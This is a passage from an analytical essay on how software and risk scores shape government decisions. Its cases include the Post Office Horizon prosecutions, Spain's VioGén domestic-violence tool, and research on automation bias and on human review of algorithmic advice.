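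In 2014 the agency released version 9.0 of eCAT. According to a notice to staff, Administrative Message 14056, the new version prevented examiners from "inadvertently" using medical-vocational rule 204.00 to direct a determination. That rule points towards a finding of not disabled for people who can still do heavy or very heavy work. The update changed what examiners could do with the rule in every office at once, without any change to the regulation that contains it.

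Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, thinks the main danger is in the record. Suppose the law allows an examiner to reason in three ways, but the software lets the examiner enter only two. The third will never appear in an explanation. A judge who reads the file can't tell whether the examiner considered and rejected that reasoning or had no way to enter it. The applicant can't challenge the omission because she doesn't know about it.

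The change to rule 204.00 is weak evidence of harm. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was stopping a mistake. Since the rule points towards refusal, blocking it seems more likely to have helped applicants than to have hurt them. Talbert gives no figures for how many claims came out differently. An applicant who appeals far enough also gets a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge, who doesn't have to follow eCAT's screens. But the episode does show that an agency can change how a regulation works through a software release, and it could make a harsher change in the same way.

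Immigration and Customs Enforcement made a harsher change to its Risk Classification Assessment, a tool its officers use that recommends whether to detain or release a person. The agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations, and Talbert cites a study estimating that this halved the number of releases. He accepts that this is the stronger example because the agency eliminated an outcome rather than just one way of reaching it.

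Ruth's case is closer to eCAT. An officer may believe her about the hospital but have no field to record it in. If Ruth appeals, the tribunal will see a form that arrived nine days late and no sign that anyone thought she had an excuse.

### From officials to designers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this kind of change at the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. They started from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term "street-level bureaucrat" for an official, such as a welfare officer, who deals with people directly and has much freedom in applying the rules. In a street-level bureaucracy, that official makes the decision.

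In what Bovens and Zouridis called a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but they enter information into a computer program that does much of the deciding. In a system-level bureaucracy, officials no longer handle individual cases. For example, a roadside camera photographs a speeding car, and a computer finds the owner in the vehicle register and issues a fine. The remaining staff design the system, manage it, or answer questions from the public.

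Discretion, the freedom to choose how a rule applies, moves from officials to system designers. Suppose a law gives a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. A street-level official can decide what to do about a student who rents the flat above her parents' shop. In a system-level bureaucracy, a designer has to settle such questions before any student applies, perhaps by comparing house numbers in two databases, and that choice then binds everyone. Bovens and Zouridis worried that designers were making something very like law without the supervision that constitutions provide for legislators and officials. They wanted agencies to publish the rules in their systems and to keep a way of dealing with unforeseen hardship.

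Their account fits offices that process large numbers of similar cases under fairly precise rules. They did not claim that it fits the work of teachers or nurses. The account needs some adjustment for learned models, because nobody writes the condition about house numbers into them. Designers choose what the model should predict and which past cases it learns from, and those choices settle many individual decisions that nobody has considered.

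Danielle Citron made a legal version of this argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). An American agency that wants to adopt a binding rule must usually publish a draft and let the public comment. Citron argued that agencies were making rules without this process whenever programmers translated policy into code. Programmers are rarely lawyers, policies are full of exceptions, and code must be unambiguous, so the translation can alter the policy. A misreading in the code affects every case, rather than only the cases of one official, so it has the force of a new rule even if nobody intended one.

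One of her main examples was Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law.

The rule was plainly unlawful, and a lawyer who tested the software could have caught the error, so public comment would probably not have been the best protection against it. Citron's procedural argument is more persuasive where the law permits several readings and a programmer picks one, because then the agency has a real choice to make and the public has a reason to be heard. Talbert proposes a similar limit, under which an agency should consider formal rule-making when officials have to use a program for decisions about benefits or liberty, the program restricts lawful reasoning across cases, and its structure ends up in the record that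 courts review. Interface changes, such as a new button or a rearranged screen, would not qualify.

### What officials do with discretion

The loss of official discretion can be a gain as well as a cost. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants while another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. The choice of judge could matter more than anything an applicant said. Even a rather poor fixed rule would at least have treated these applicants alike.

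There is also evidence that automation can reduce prejudice. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Sabrina Howell, Theresa Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examined loans to American businesses under the Paycheck Protection Program during the pandemic. The government bore the credit risk, so lenders had little financial reason to prefer one eligible firm to another. Black-owned firms got their loans disproportionately from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Removing human bias was only part of the explanation, since automation also made small loans worthwhile for banks and let them reach customers further away.

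An earlier study, Jeffrey Wenger and Vicky Wilkins's *At the Discretion of Rogue Agents* (2009), found that women became more likely to receive unemployment benefits after American states began taking claims by telephone instead of in person. The change left officials less room for judgment. This is weaker evidence of prejudice, because a telephone call is also easier to fit around childcare than a trip to an office.

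In Ruth's agency, the officers who used to judge excuses may have believed claimants who spoke like them and doubted the others. The thirty-day rule removed any such bias, but it also removed Ruth's chance to explain. Whether claimants as a whole are better off depends on how biased the officers were and how many people have good excuses, and an agency could measure both. Evidence from lending suggests that officers' bias can be large enough to matter. But that doesn't justify letting designers choose the replacement rule without anyone watching.

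### Leaving the person to disprove the output

An output gains force when it stands unless the person affected disproves it. American employers can check a new employee's right to work with E-Verify, a federal program that compares the employee's details with government records. If the details don't match, perhaps because she married and never reported her new name, the program returns a "tentative nonconfirmation". She then has eight federal working days to contact the relevant agency. The employer may not dismiss her for the mismatch while she is contesting it. If she does nothing, the result becomes final and the employer may dismiss her.

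The result is tentative on the first day. After that, if the worker doesn't answer the notice, a mismatch between two databases becomes a reason for her to lose her job, even though she may not have understood it or been able to take time off to respond. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly shifted the burden of proof onto people alleged to owe welfare debts.

This arrangement also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a program issues 1,000 notices and 200 are wrong. If 120 of the people wrongly flagged successfully contest the result and 80 give up, the agency's records will show an error rate of 12 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. The records don't distinguish the 80 who gave up from the people flagged correctly. An agency that relies on successful challenges to find its mistakes will miss the ones that affect the people least able to complain.

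### Courts that presume the computer was right

A dispute over a system's output may end up in court. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The prosecution still has to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, but it doesn't have to prove that the computer worked unless the defence first finds some evidence that it didn't.

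Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed prosecutors to use a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Post Office, which prosecuted its own cases, complained that prosecutions might fail over technical requirements and, according to the Law Gazette, "got its way". The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament legislated for it in 1999. When the repeal took effect, the courts fell back on the common-law presumption.

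The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as money that the subpostmaster had lost or stolen. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) contrasts this with about 90 convictions in the previous eleven years, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The rise from about eight convictions a year to more than fifty might have made someone ask whether the cause was the accounting system rather than the subpostmasters.

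One of them, Seema Misra, ran a branch in Surrey. In 2010, while she was pregnant, a court sentenced her to fifteen months in prison. The case against her assumed that Horizon's figure was right, and inferred that the cash should have been there and that someone had taken it. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains that the presumption supported the assumption about Horizon's figure, and that subpostmasters had practically no means of disproving it. They could tell a jury that the figures made no sense, but they could not see the software's faults from their counters, and the data that might have revealed those faults belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

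In December 2019, in a civil case that subpostmasters had jointly brought, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in bulk in 2024.

It is hard to say how much of this the presumption caused. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024), only a blog post, suggests that nobody formally invoked it in the Horizon cases, though it may still have influenced them. Computer Weekly puts much of the blame on people at the Post Office, who signed untrue statements and disregarded the truth. Section 69 might not have saved Misra either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly, and a Fujitsu employee could presumably have given similar evidence about Horizon. A rule that requires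 proof of reliability helps only if the court demands good proof and the defence can test it.

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. A year later Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to restore something like section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. The minister, Baroness Levitt, agreed that the presumption could be an enormous obstacle for defendants. But according to Parallel Parliament's record of her speeches, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, she feared that a broad repeal would bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because text messages, medical records and printouts from the driving-licence agency are all computer evidence. She saw a better case for a rule limited to prosecutions based solely or mainly on a computer's output, which would generally have covered the Horizon prosecutions but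 not most cases involving text messages.

In March 2026, Chakrabarti proposed a softer version, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative and longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited the minister's own information that France, Germany and India all require more proof of reliability than England does, and pointed out that their criminal courts still functioned. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March because the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts conduct cases.

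Those rules may not be able to remove the presumption. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence, but they record the committee's view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, the committee could make prosecutors disclose more about a system's known faults, but only Parliament or the higher courts could remove the presumption. The committee's latest amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force on 5 October 2026 and did not change the parts on expert evidence and hearsay.

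In March, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how people could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system. More disclosure would still help with that, but it would come too late for some people. Before Horizon, certain branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks on single machines and also had faults. According to Lord Beamish, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, the subpostmaster convicted in the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal has died, her elderly husband is waiting for the result, and the Post Office is opposing the appeal.

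## Do human reviewers keep control of the decision?

Agencies that adopt a scoring system often leave the decision to an official, who can reject the system's output. Spain has done this nationally since 2007 with VioGén, software that estimates how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. When a woman reports her partner or former partner, a police officer interviews her and fills in a form with 35 questions, such as whether he used a weapon or has become more violent in the last six months. The software gives each answer a fixed weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. A woman at extreme risk gets round-the-clock police protection, while one at low risk may get little more than follow-up calls.

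*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, reports that officers may raise the risk level but never lower it, and that the designers of an earlier version chose the cut-offs partly to match the number of women at each level to the resources available for protecting them. "Low risk" therefore partly means low priority, and an officer who raises the level commits her station to patrols it may not be able to provide.

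Spanish police officers keep the risk level assigned by the VioGén software in about 95 per cent of cases. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star, attributes the figure to Spanish officials, but it seems to come from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which is where Eticas got it. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also trace it to a study from that year. The police have changed the assessment form at least twice since then, so today's rate could be different. In one passage, Eticas changes the figure to 95 per cent of officers, which is a different claim, because every officer could change one level in twenty and the rate across cases would still be 95 per cent.

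### What happened to women with low scores

According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8 per cent of women at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those at low risk have reported further harm. The ministry also counts 247 women whose current or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment, but it would not disclose their scores. The New York Times found the scores of 98 of these women in judicial reports from 2010 to 2022, and 55 had scored negligible or low. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) mistakenly gives the figure as 55 of 247, but nobody outside the ministry knows the scores of the other 149.

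Most women get low scores, so many of the dead would have had low scores even if VioGén worked fairly well. In 2024 about 83 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest levels. If scores were unrelated to danger, about 81 of the 98 women would have been at those levels, rather than 55. On these figures, a woman with a medium score or higher was nearly four times as likely to be killed by her partner as a woman with a lower one, despite the extra protection. The comparison is rough because it uses a recent caseload but deaths from earlier years. The ministry also objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. The score seems to contain some information about danger, but it misses a great deal.

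Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. According to the police report, she was tired during questioning and wanted to get home. VioGén rated her at low risk, and the officers accepted that rating. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the Times that the police never interviewed them. Hemid got a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it. Her brother-in-law says her lawyer told him that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Seven weeks after the beating, her husband stabbed her to death.

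An officer who wanted to overrule Hemid's score would have needed information that the police had not collected. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly got low scores because she was too frightened to tell the police everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her give a fuller account, her level rose to extreme. In both cases the interview mattered at least as much as the officer's right to change the result.

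Judges also see the VioGén scores. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. But a judge in Malaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women with low scores and sometimes finds no danger where the score is high. The criminologist Juan José Medina says that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the police or the courts.

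### Why a high acceptance rate does not prove deference

With VioGén, officers end up at the software's risk level in 95 cases out of 100. If they would have chosen the same level in 90 without it, its net effect is five cases. If they would have chosen the same level in only 60, the net effect is 35. The acceptance rate is the same either way, and nobody seems to have measured what Spanish officers would decide alone.

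An effect of five cases can still be a serious loss of control. In the first example, the officers would have disagreed with the software in ten cases, and they followed it in five of them. That proportion matters for de facto authority, because an official who follows a system only when she already agrees with it keeps control of the decision. Similarly, clerks in Polish job centres changed the computer's category for an unemployed person in fewer than one case in a hundred, but this rate does not show how often they disagreed with the computer.

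An officer also uses her judgment before there is a score. She has to decide whether a man's behaviour counts as controlling, for example, and if she thinks the woman is in danger, she may answer the doubtful questions accordingly. The score will then match her view because she helped to produce it. The software calculates the score after she has filled in the form, so the score cannot influence her answers at the first assessment. This limits Sanz Gallardo's argument that the score acts as an anchor, a first value that influences how officers interpret the interview and the warning signs. Anchoring could still affect follow-up assessments, as well as a judge who sees the score before hearing the woman.

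To separate agreement from influence, researchers can compare people who receive advice with similar people who do not, or check whether people change their initial answers after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that also recorded whether the advice was right. Following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, so a person who always agrees with a very accurate system may score well without exercising any judgment. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies, so it is hard to say how far the results apply to police officers or judges.

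### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without it. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the problems it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

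Medical studies show a smaller effect. In *Automation Bias* (2012), Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies and pooled the results where possible. Wrong advice from a decision-support program raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made a personnel decision about teachers, the kind of decision officials make. They received a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, though the algorithm may still have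 influenced their decisions.

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A reviewer who did this would correct the system's errors for some people and leave the same errors in place for others. However, the pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which was run with 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

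In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. They showed only some of the participants each defendant's risk score. People who saw the score predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the score alone, and they could not tell when it was wrong. Seeing the score also raised their predictions more for black defendants, and lowered them more for white defendants, than the scores justified.

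*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) also found that algorithmic support made predictions more accurate. The participating professionals valued it for training and for double-checking difficult cases, but did not want a fully automated system.

A risk score can improve people's predictions without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 people decide whether to release defendants or approve government loans. Seeing a score changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty or an applicant's need. For loans, this reduced the aid they awarded by 8.3 per cent, although nobody had told them to be more cautious. A government that introduced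 such a score could therefore tighten its loan policy without deciding to.

### Advice from language models

A language model gives reasons along with its answer, which might help a reviewer spot mistakes or might make them more convincing. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others.

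That comparison mixes two effects, because the doctors with bad advice also lost the benefit of good advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, including people without AI for comparison. The questions were short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could ignore the chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their performance, but wrong advice still harmed it.

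Each puzzle had one right answer, which a careful person could find in a minute. Ruth's officer has a harder task, because she must decide whether a hospital stay is a good reason for a late form, and there may be no measurement or calculation that settles it.

### People who reject the software

Other experiments show the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as the success of business students, and let them choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform them. They forgave similar errors in a human more easily.

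Doctors can also ignore good advice from a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 25 of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors scored 76 per cent on a set of cases and the others scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone did much better than either group.

American judges often depart from scores too. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied criminal sentencing in Virginia. After the state introduced risk assessment, defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. But judges seemed to use the scores less over time, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who reoffend more often but whom courts have long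 regarded as less culpable. A judge who overrides a score for this reason is considering culpability, which the score leaves out, rather than making a prediction error.

Human overrides do not necessarily improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail decisions. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have misbehaved if released, so the researchers compared judges who handled similar defendants but released different shares of them. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent did worse than it, and most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to overreact less to dramatic details.

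These findings support the view of VioGén's defenders that officers should not change the result much. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a Spanish book on the system, advises users of statistical risk tools to keep professionals' judgment from contaminating the estimates. But it also cites a comparison of more than 120 tools, in different countries, which found no difference in results between purely statistical methods and structured ones that leave the final rating to a professional. The Virginia evidence also shows that predictive accuracy is an incomplete measure of overrides, because courts are supposed to consider other things too.

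Reviewers can also be better at finding errors than the average bail judge. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. The staff did not know this, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They could compare each score with the caller's account and the county's records.

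Adding a human does not make a system safer by default. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. It also tended to do worse on decisions than on tasks such as writing.

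### Why checking stops

Careful people can stop checking for a simple economic reason. A reviewer gains from a check only if

error rate × chance of catching the error × value of catching it > cost of checking

Suppose that the program at Ruth's agency is wrong in 2 per cent of files, and that an officer who checks a file carefully catches half of the errors. Catching one saves her office 60 minutes of work on an appeal, and a check takes 10 minutes. The expected gain is

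0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes

Checking a file would take the officer ten minutes and save her an average of 36 seconds. An honest and competent officer who reasons this way will check nothing. Checking would be worthwhile only if the program were wrong in at least a third of files, or if a caught error were worth at least 1,000 minutes, almost 17 hours.

Catching an error may well be worth that much to Ruth, who could lose months of income, and in Spain it may save a life. But the officer weighs the burdens and benefits to herself. Some officers will check anyway out of conscience, but they need time to do it. A police union quoted in The Star says that in parts of Spain one officer has to look after more than 100 women. Eticas reports that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload, though it gives no figures.

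Checking becomes less worthwhile as the software improves. If its error rate falls from 10 per cent to 2, the expected gain from a check falls from 3 minutes to 0.6. The chance of catching an error may also fall, because people are bad at noticing rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

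Extra work can also discourage reviewers from overriding a system. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review suggestions from an AI. Those who had to correct wrong suggestions accepted more of them than those who only had to flag them. If Ruth's agency makes officers justify every override in writing, but not every acceptance, it should expect fewer overrides, including fewer correct ones.

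A reviewer also has to consider her reputation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright studied bail judges in Kentucky who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient made judges considerably more lenient in borderline cases, apparently because they would get less of the blame if the defendant committed a crime. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, thinks police officers are less protected. She told the New York Times that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame the human monitor when it fails. Even so, officers have reason to accept a low score, because they can point to the software afterwards and raising the score would mean finding patrols immediately.

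### How authority changes effort

The checking calculation holds the officer's job fixed. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans study how her effort depends on who has the right to decide. Their model resembles Aghion and Tirole's, except that an employer divides authority between a human and an AI. The employer may prefer the AI's choices but also wants the human to keep investigating.

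A simplified version shows the effect. An officer finds the right answer to a case with probability e, and the effort costs her e²/2. The answer is worth v to her. The AI has an answer with probability p, and its answer is worth a fraction a of v to her, because it may not care about the same things. If she has authority, the AI's answer counts only when she has none, and her best level of effort is

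e = v(1 − ap)

If the AI has authority, her answer counts only when the AI has none, and her best level is

e = v(1 − p)

If v is 0.8, p is 0.9 and a is 0.7 (invented numbers), the officer finds the answer in about 30 per cent of cases when she has authority and in 8 per cent when the AI has it. When the AI can answer nearly everything, an officer who is needed only for the remaining cases has little reason to study a file.

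Formal authority does not always keep the officer working hard, though. If the AI's choices suit her perfectly, so that a is 1, she investigates only 8 per cent of cases successfully under either arrangement. Even when she can overrule the AI, she makes little effort because she expects it to do what she would have done. Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude from this kind of reasoning that an employer who needs human effort may do better to leave the human in charge, invest less in making the AI reliable, and even choose a biased AI, because a human who distrusts the AI will keep working.

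This model of incentives leaves out professional pride and fear of bad press. A public agency could also hardly defend buying a worse system to keep its staff attentive, because claimants would suffer from the extra errors that the staff missed. The model is more useful as a warning that human review may weaken when an agency improves its software.

### Rules that require a reviewer

Many governments nevertheless rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it. He argues that the evidence does not support their assumption that people can do this job, since people generally cannot judge when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they intervene. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they let an agency justify adopting a faulty system by saying that a person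 will catch its mistakes, and let the agency and the vendor blame that person when she doesn't. *El Estado algorítmico*, a study of VioGén and the Catalan risk tool RisCanvi, similarly considers the European Union's legal duty of human oversight ineffective in practice.

Green wants to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show that its proposed form of review works. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it. His demand for evidence seems right, but his account of human ability is somewhat too bleak. The screeners in Allegheny County and a tenth of the bail judges did add something, and an agency could try to find out what they did differently.

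Trials of ways to improve review have had mixed results. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved people's reliance on AI, five found that it made reliance worse and six found no clear effect. The successful interventions tend to change what reviewers weigh when deciding whether to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with help from an AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made verifying the answer much easier than solving the maze from scratch. An explanation that takes as long to check as the task itself is unlikely to help. For Ruth's officer, a note that reads "refused: form nine days late, hospital letter on page 4" would be more useful than a list of the factors behind a score.

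Another approach makes people think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several designs with 199 participants. Making people answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced over-reliance more than simply showing them explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024), people judged fictional defendants, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before their own judgment than after it.

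An officer who decides first does the whole job herself every time, so software bought to save her time will not save much. An agency can save more time by concentrating its reviewers' attention on the riskiest cases. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading* (Kristina Lång and colleagues, 2023) reports a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women in which software sorted breast scans by risk. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores and one read the rest, so a human still looked at every scan. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists detected slightly more cancers in the group with the software, with 44 per cent less reading work.

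Spain's latest reform mostly changes what goes into the score. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that VioGén 2 can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, that police must enter more information about her, and that some women will get a personal protection plan. Sanz Gallardo thinks this gives officers more room for judgment. The reform may well produce better scores, and it would have helped in a case like Hemid's if someone had interviewed the neighbours. But a longer form also takes time that an officer might have spent questioning the score.

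Spain could measure how much its police officers defer to the software, and no woman would have to be denied protection. Researchers have pointed out that the police cannot ethically set up a control group of victims to measure the system's effect. But the police could have half of the officers write down their own rating before seeing the software's, and give every woman the protection that goes with the higher of the two.

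## Does handing over a decision imply belief that the system is competent?

If Spain ran that test and found that many officers abandon their own rating for the software's, the police would know how much officers defer, but not why. One officer may defer because she thinks VioGén's ratings are more accurate than her own, while another may think they are poor but follow them because her station has no patrols to spare. The ministry's motives are equally unclear, since it may keep the system because it works or because nothing else would get through the caseload.

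Endorsement is the belief, or the public claim, that a system is competent to make the decision people delegate to it. Either can exist without the other. For example, an agency can praise its software in a press release while the staff who use it think it is worthless.

### Why delegation looks like endorsement

People usually delegate to someone they think is competent. A woman who hires an accountant presumably expects him to get her taxes right, and if she said later that she had always thought he was incompetent, her friends would wonder why she hired him. Ruth could similarly reason from her refusal letter that the agency surely wouldn't let a program turn people down unless it thought the program could tell a good claim from a bad one.

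Deployers encourage this inference. A minister would find it hard to announce a system that cost less than the staff but made more mistakes. When Poland started using software to sort unemployed people in 2014, the official aims, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, were support tailored to individual needs, less bureaucratic inefficiency and better value for money.

Researchers also often infer trust from reliance. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) point out that trust in an AI system and reliance on it are different concepts, yet studies measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the system's advice. This approach comes from research on industrial machine operators who had to decide when to leave the machinery running by itself. The count is a fair sign of trust if people can choose freely and gain nothing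 by following bad advice. In an office where disagreeing with the computer means extra paperwork, the count may also include times when people followed its advice just to avoid the paperwork.

Dennett's fear that people credit machines with too much understanding also fits the view that delegation implies endorsement.

### Ways to avoid deciding

In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) describe a different reason for delegating, which is to avoid ordinary decisions or make them less of a burden. They call the choice of a strategy for doing this a second-order decision, and they list eight such strategies. People can delegate, follow a strict rule, adopt a presumption that gives way to strong evidence, set a loose standard such as driving slowly in snow, stick to a routine, take a small step that they can reverse, use a mental shortcut such as voting by party, or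 pick at random.

Roughly, rational people on this account try to minimise the combined burden of making decisions and getting them wrong. A delegate's competence affects only the burden of getting them wrong, so a delegate who makes more mistakes can still be worth having if he saves enough effort. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit even count drawing a card as a kind of delegation, and people who draw a card to choose between two jobs don't believe the draw can identify the better one.

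The article also contains support for the opposite view, since it states that the case for delegation depends largely on whether a reliable delegate is available. But that is advice about when to delegate, and people can ignore it.

In their scheme, delegating to a person takes little thought beforehand and leaves the thinking to the delegate, while a rule takes a lot of thought beforehand and little afterwards. A program like the date check at Ruth's agency is closer to a rule, and people who adopt a strict rule generally know that it will get some cases wrong. A legislature that sets a speed limit, for example, realises that it will sometimes catch a careful driver taking a friend to hospital. Adopting a fixed-rule program can likewise mean accepting some mistakes for the sake of simplicity. A language model that has to work out what counts as a "good reason" is more like a human delegate,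 because nobody has settled the answer in advance.

### Motives other than confidence

The most obvious motive for handing over a decision is cost. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit explain that American disability claims are decided largely by rules because there are so many of them. The rules produce a significant number of errors, but considering every claim individually would be too expensive.

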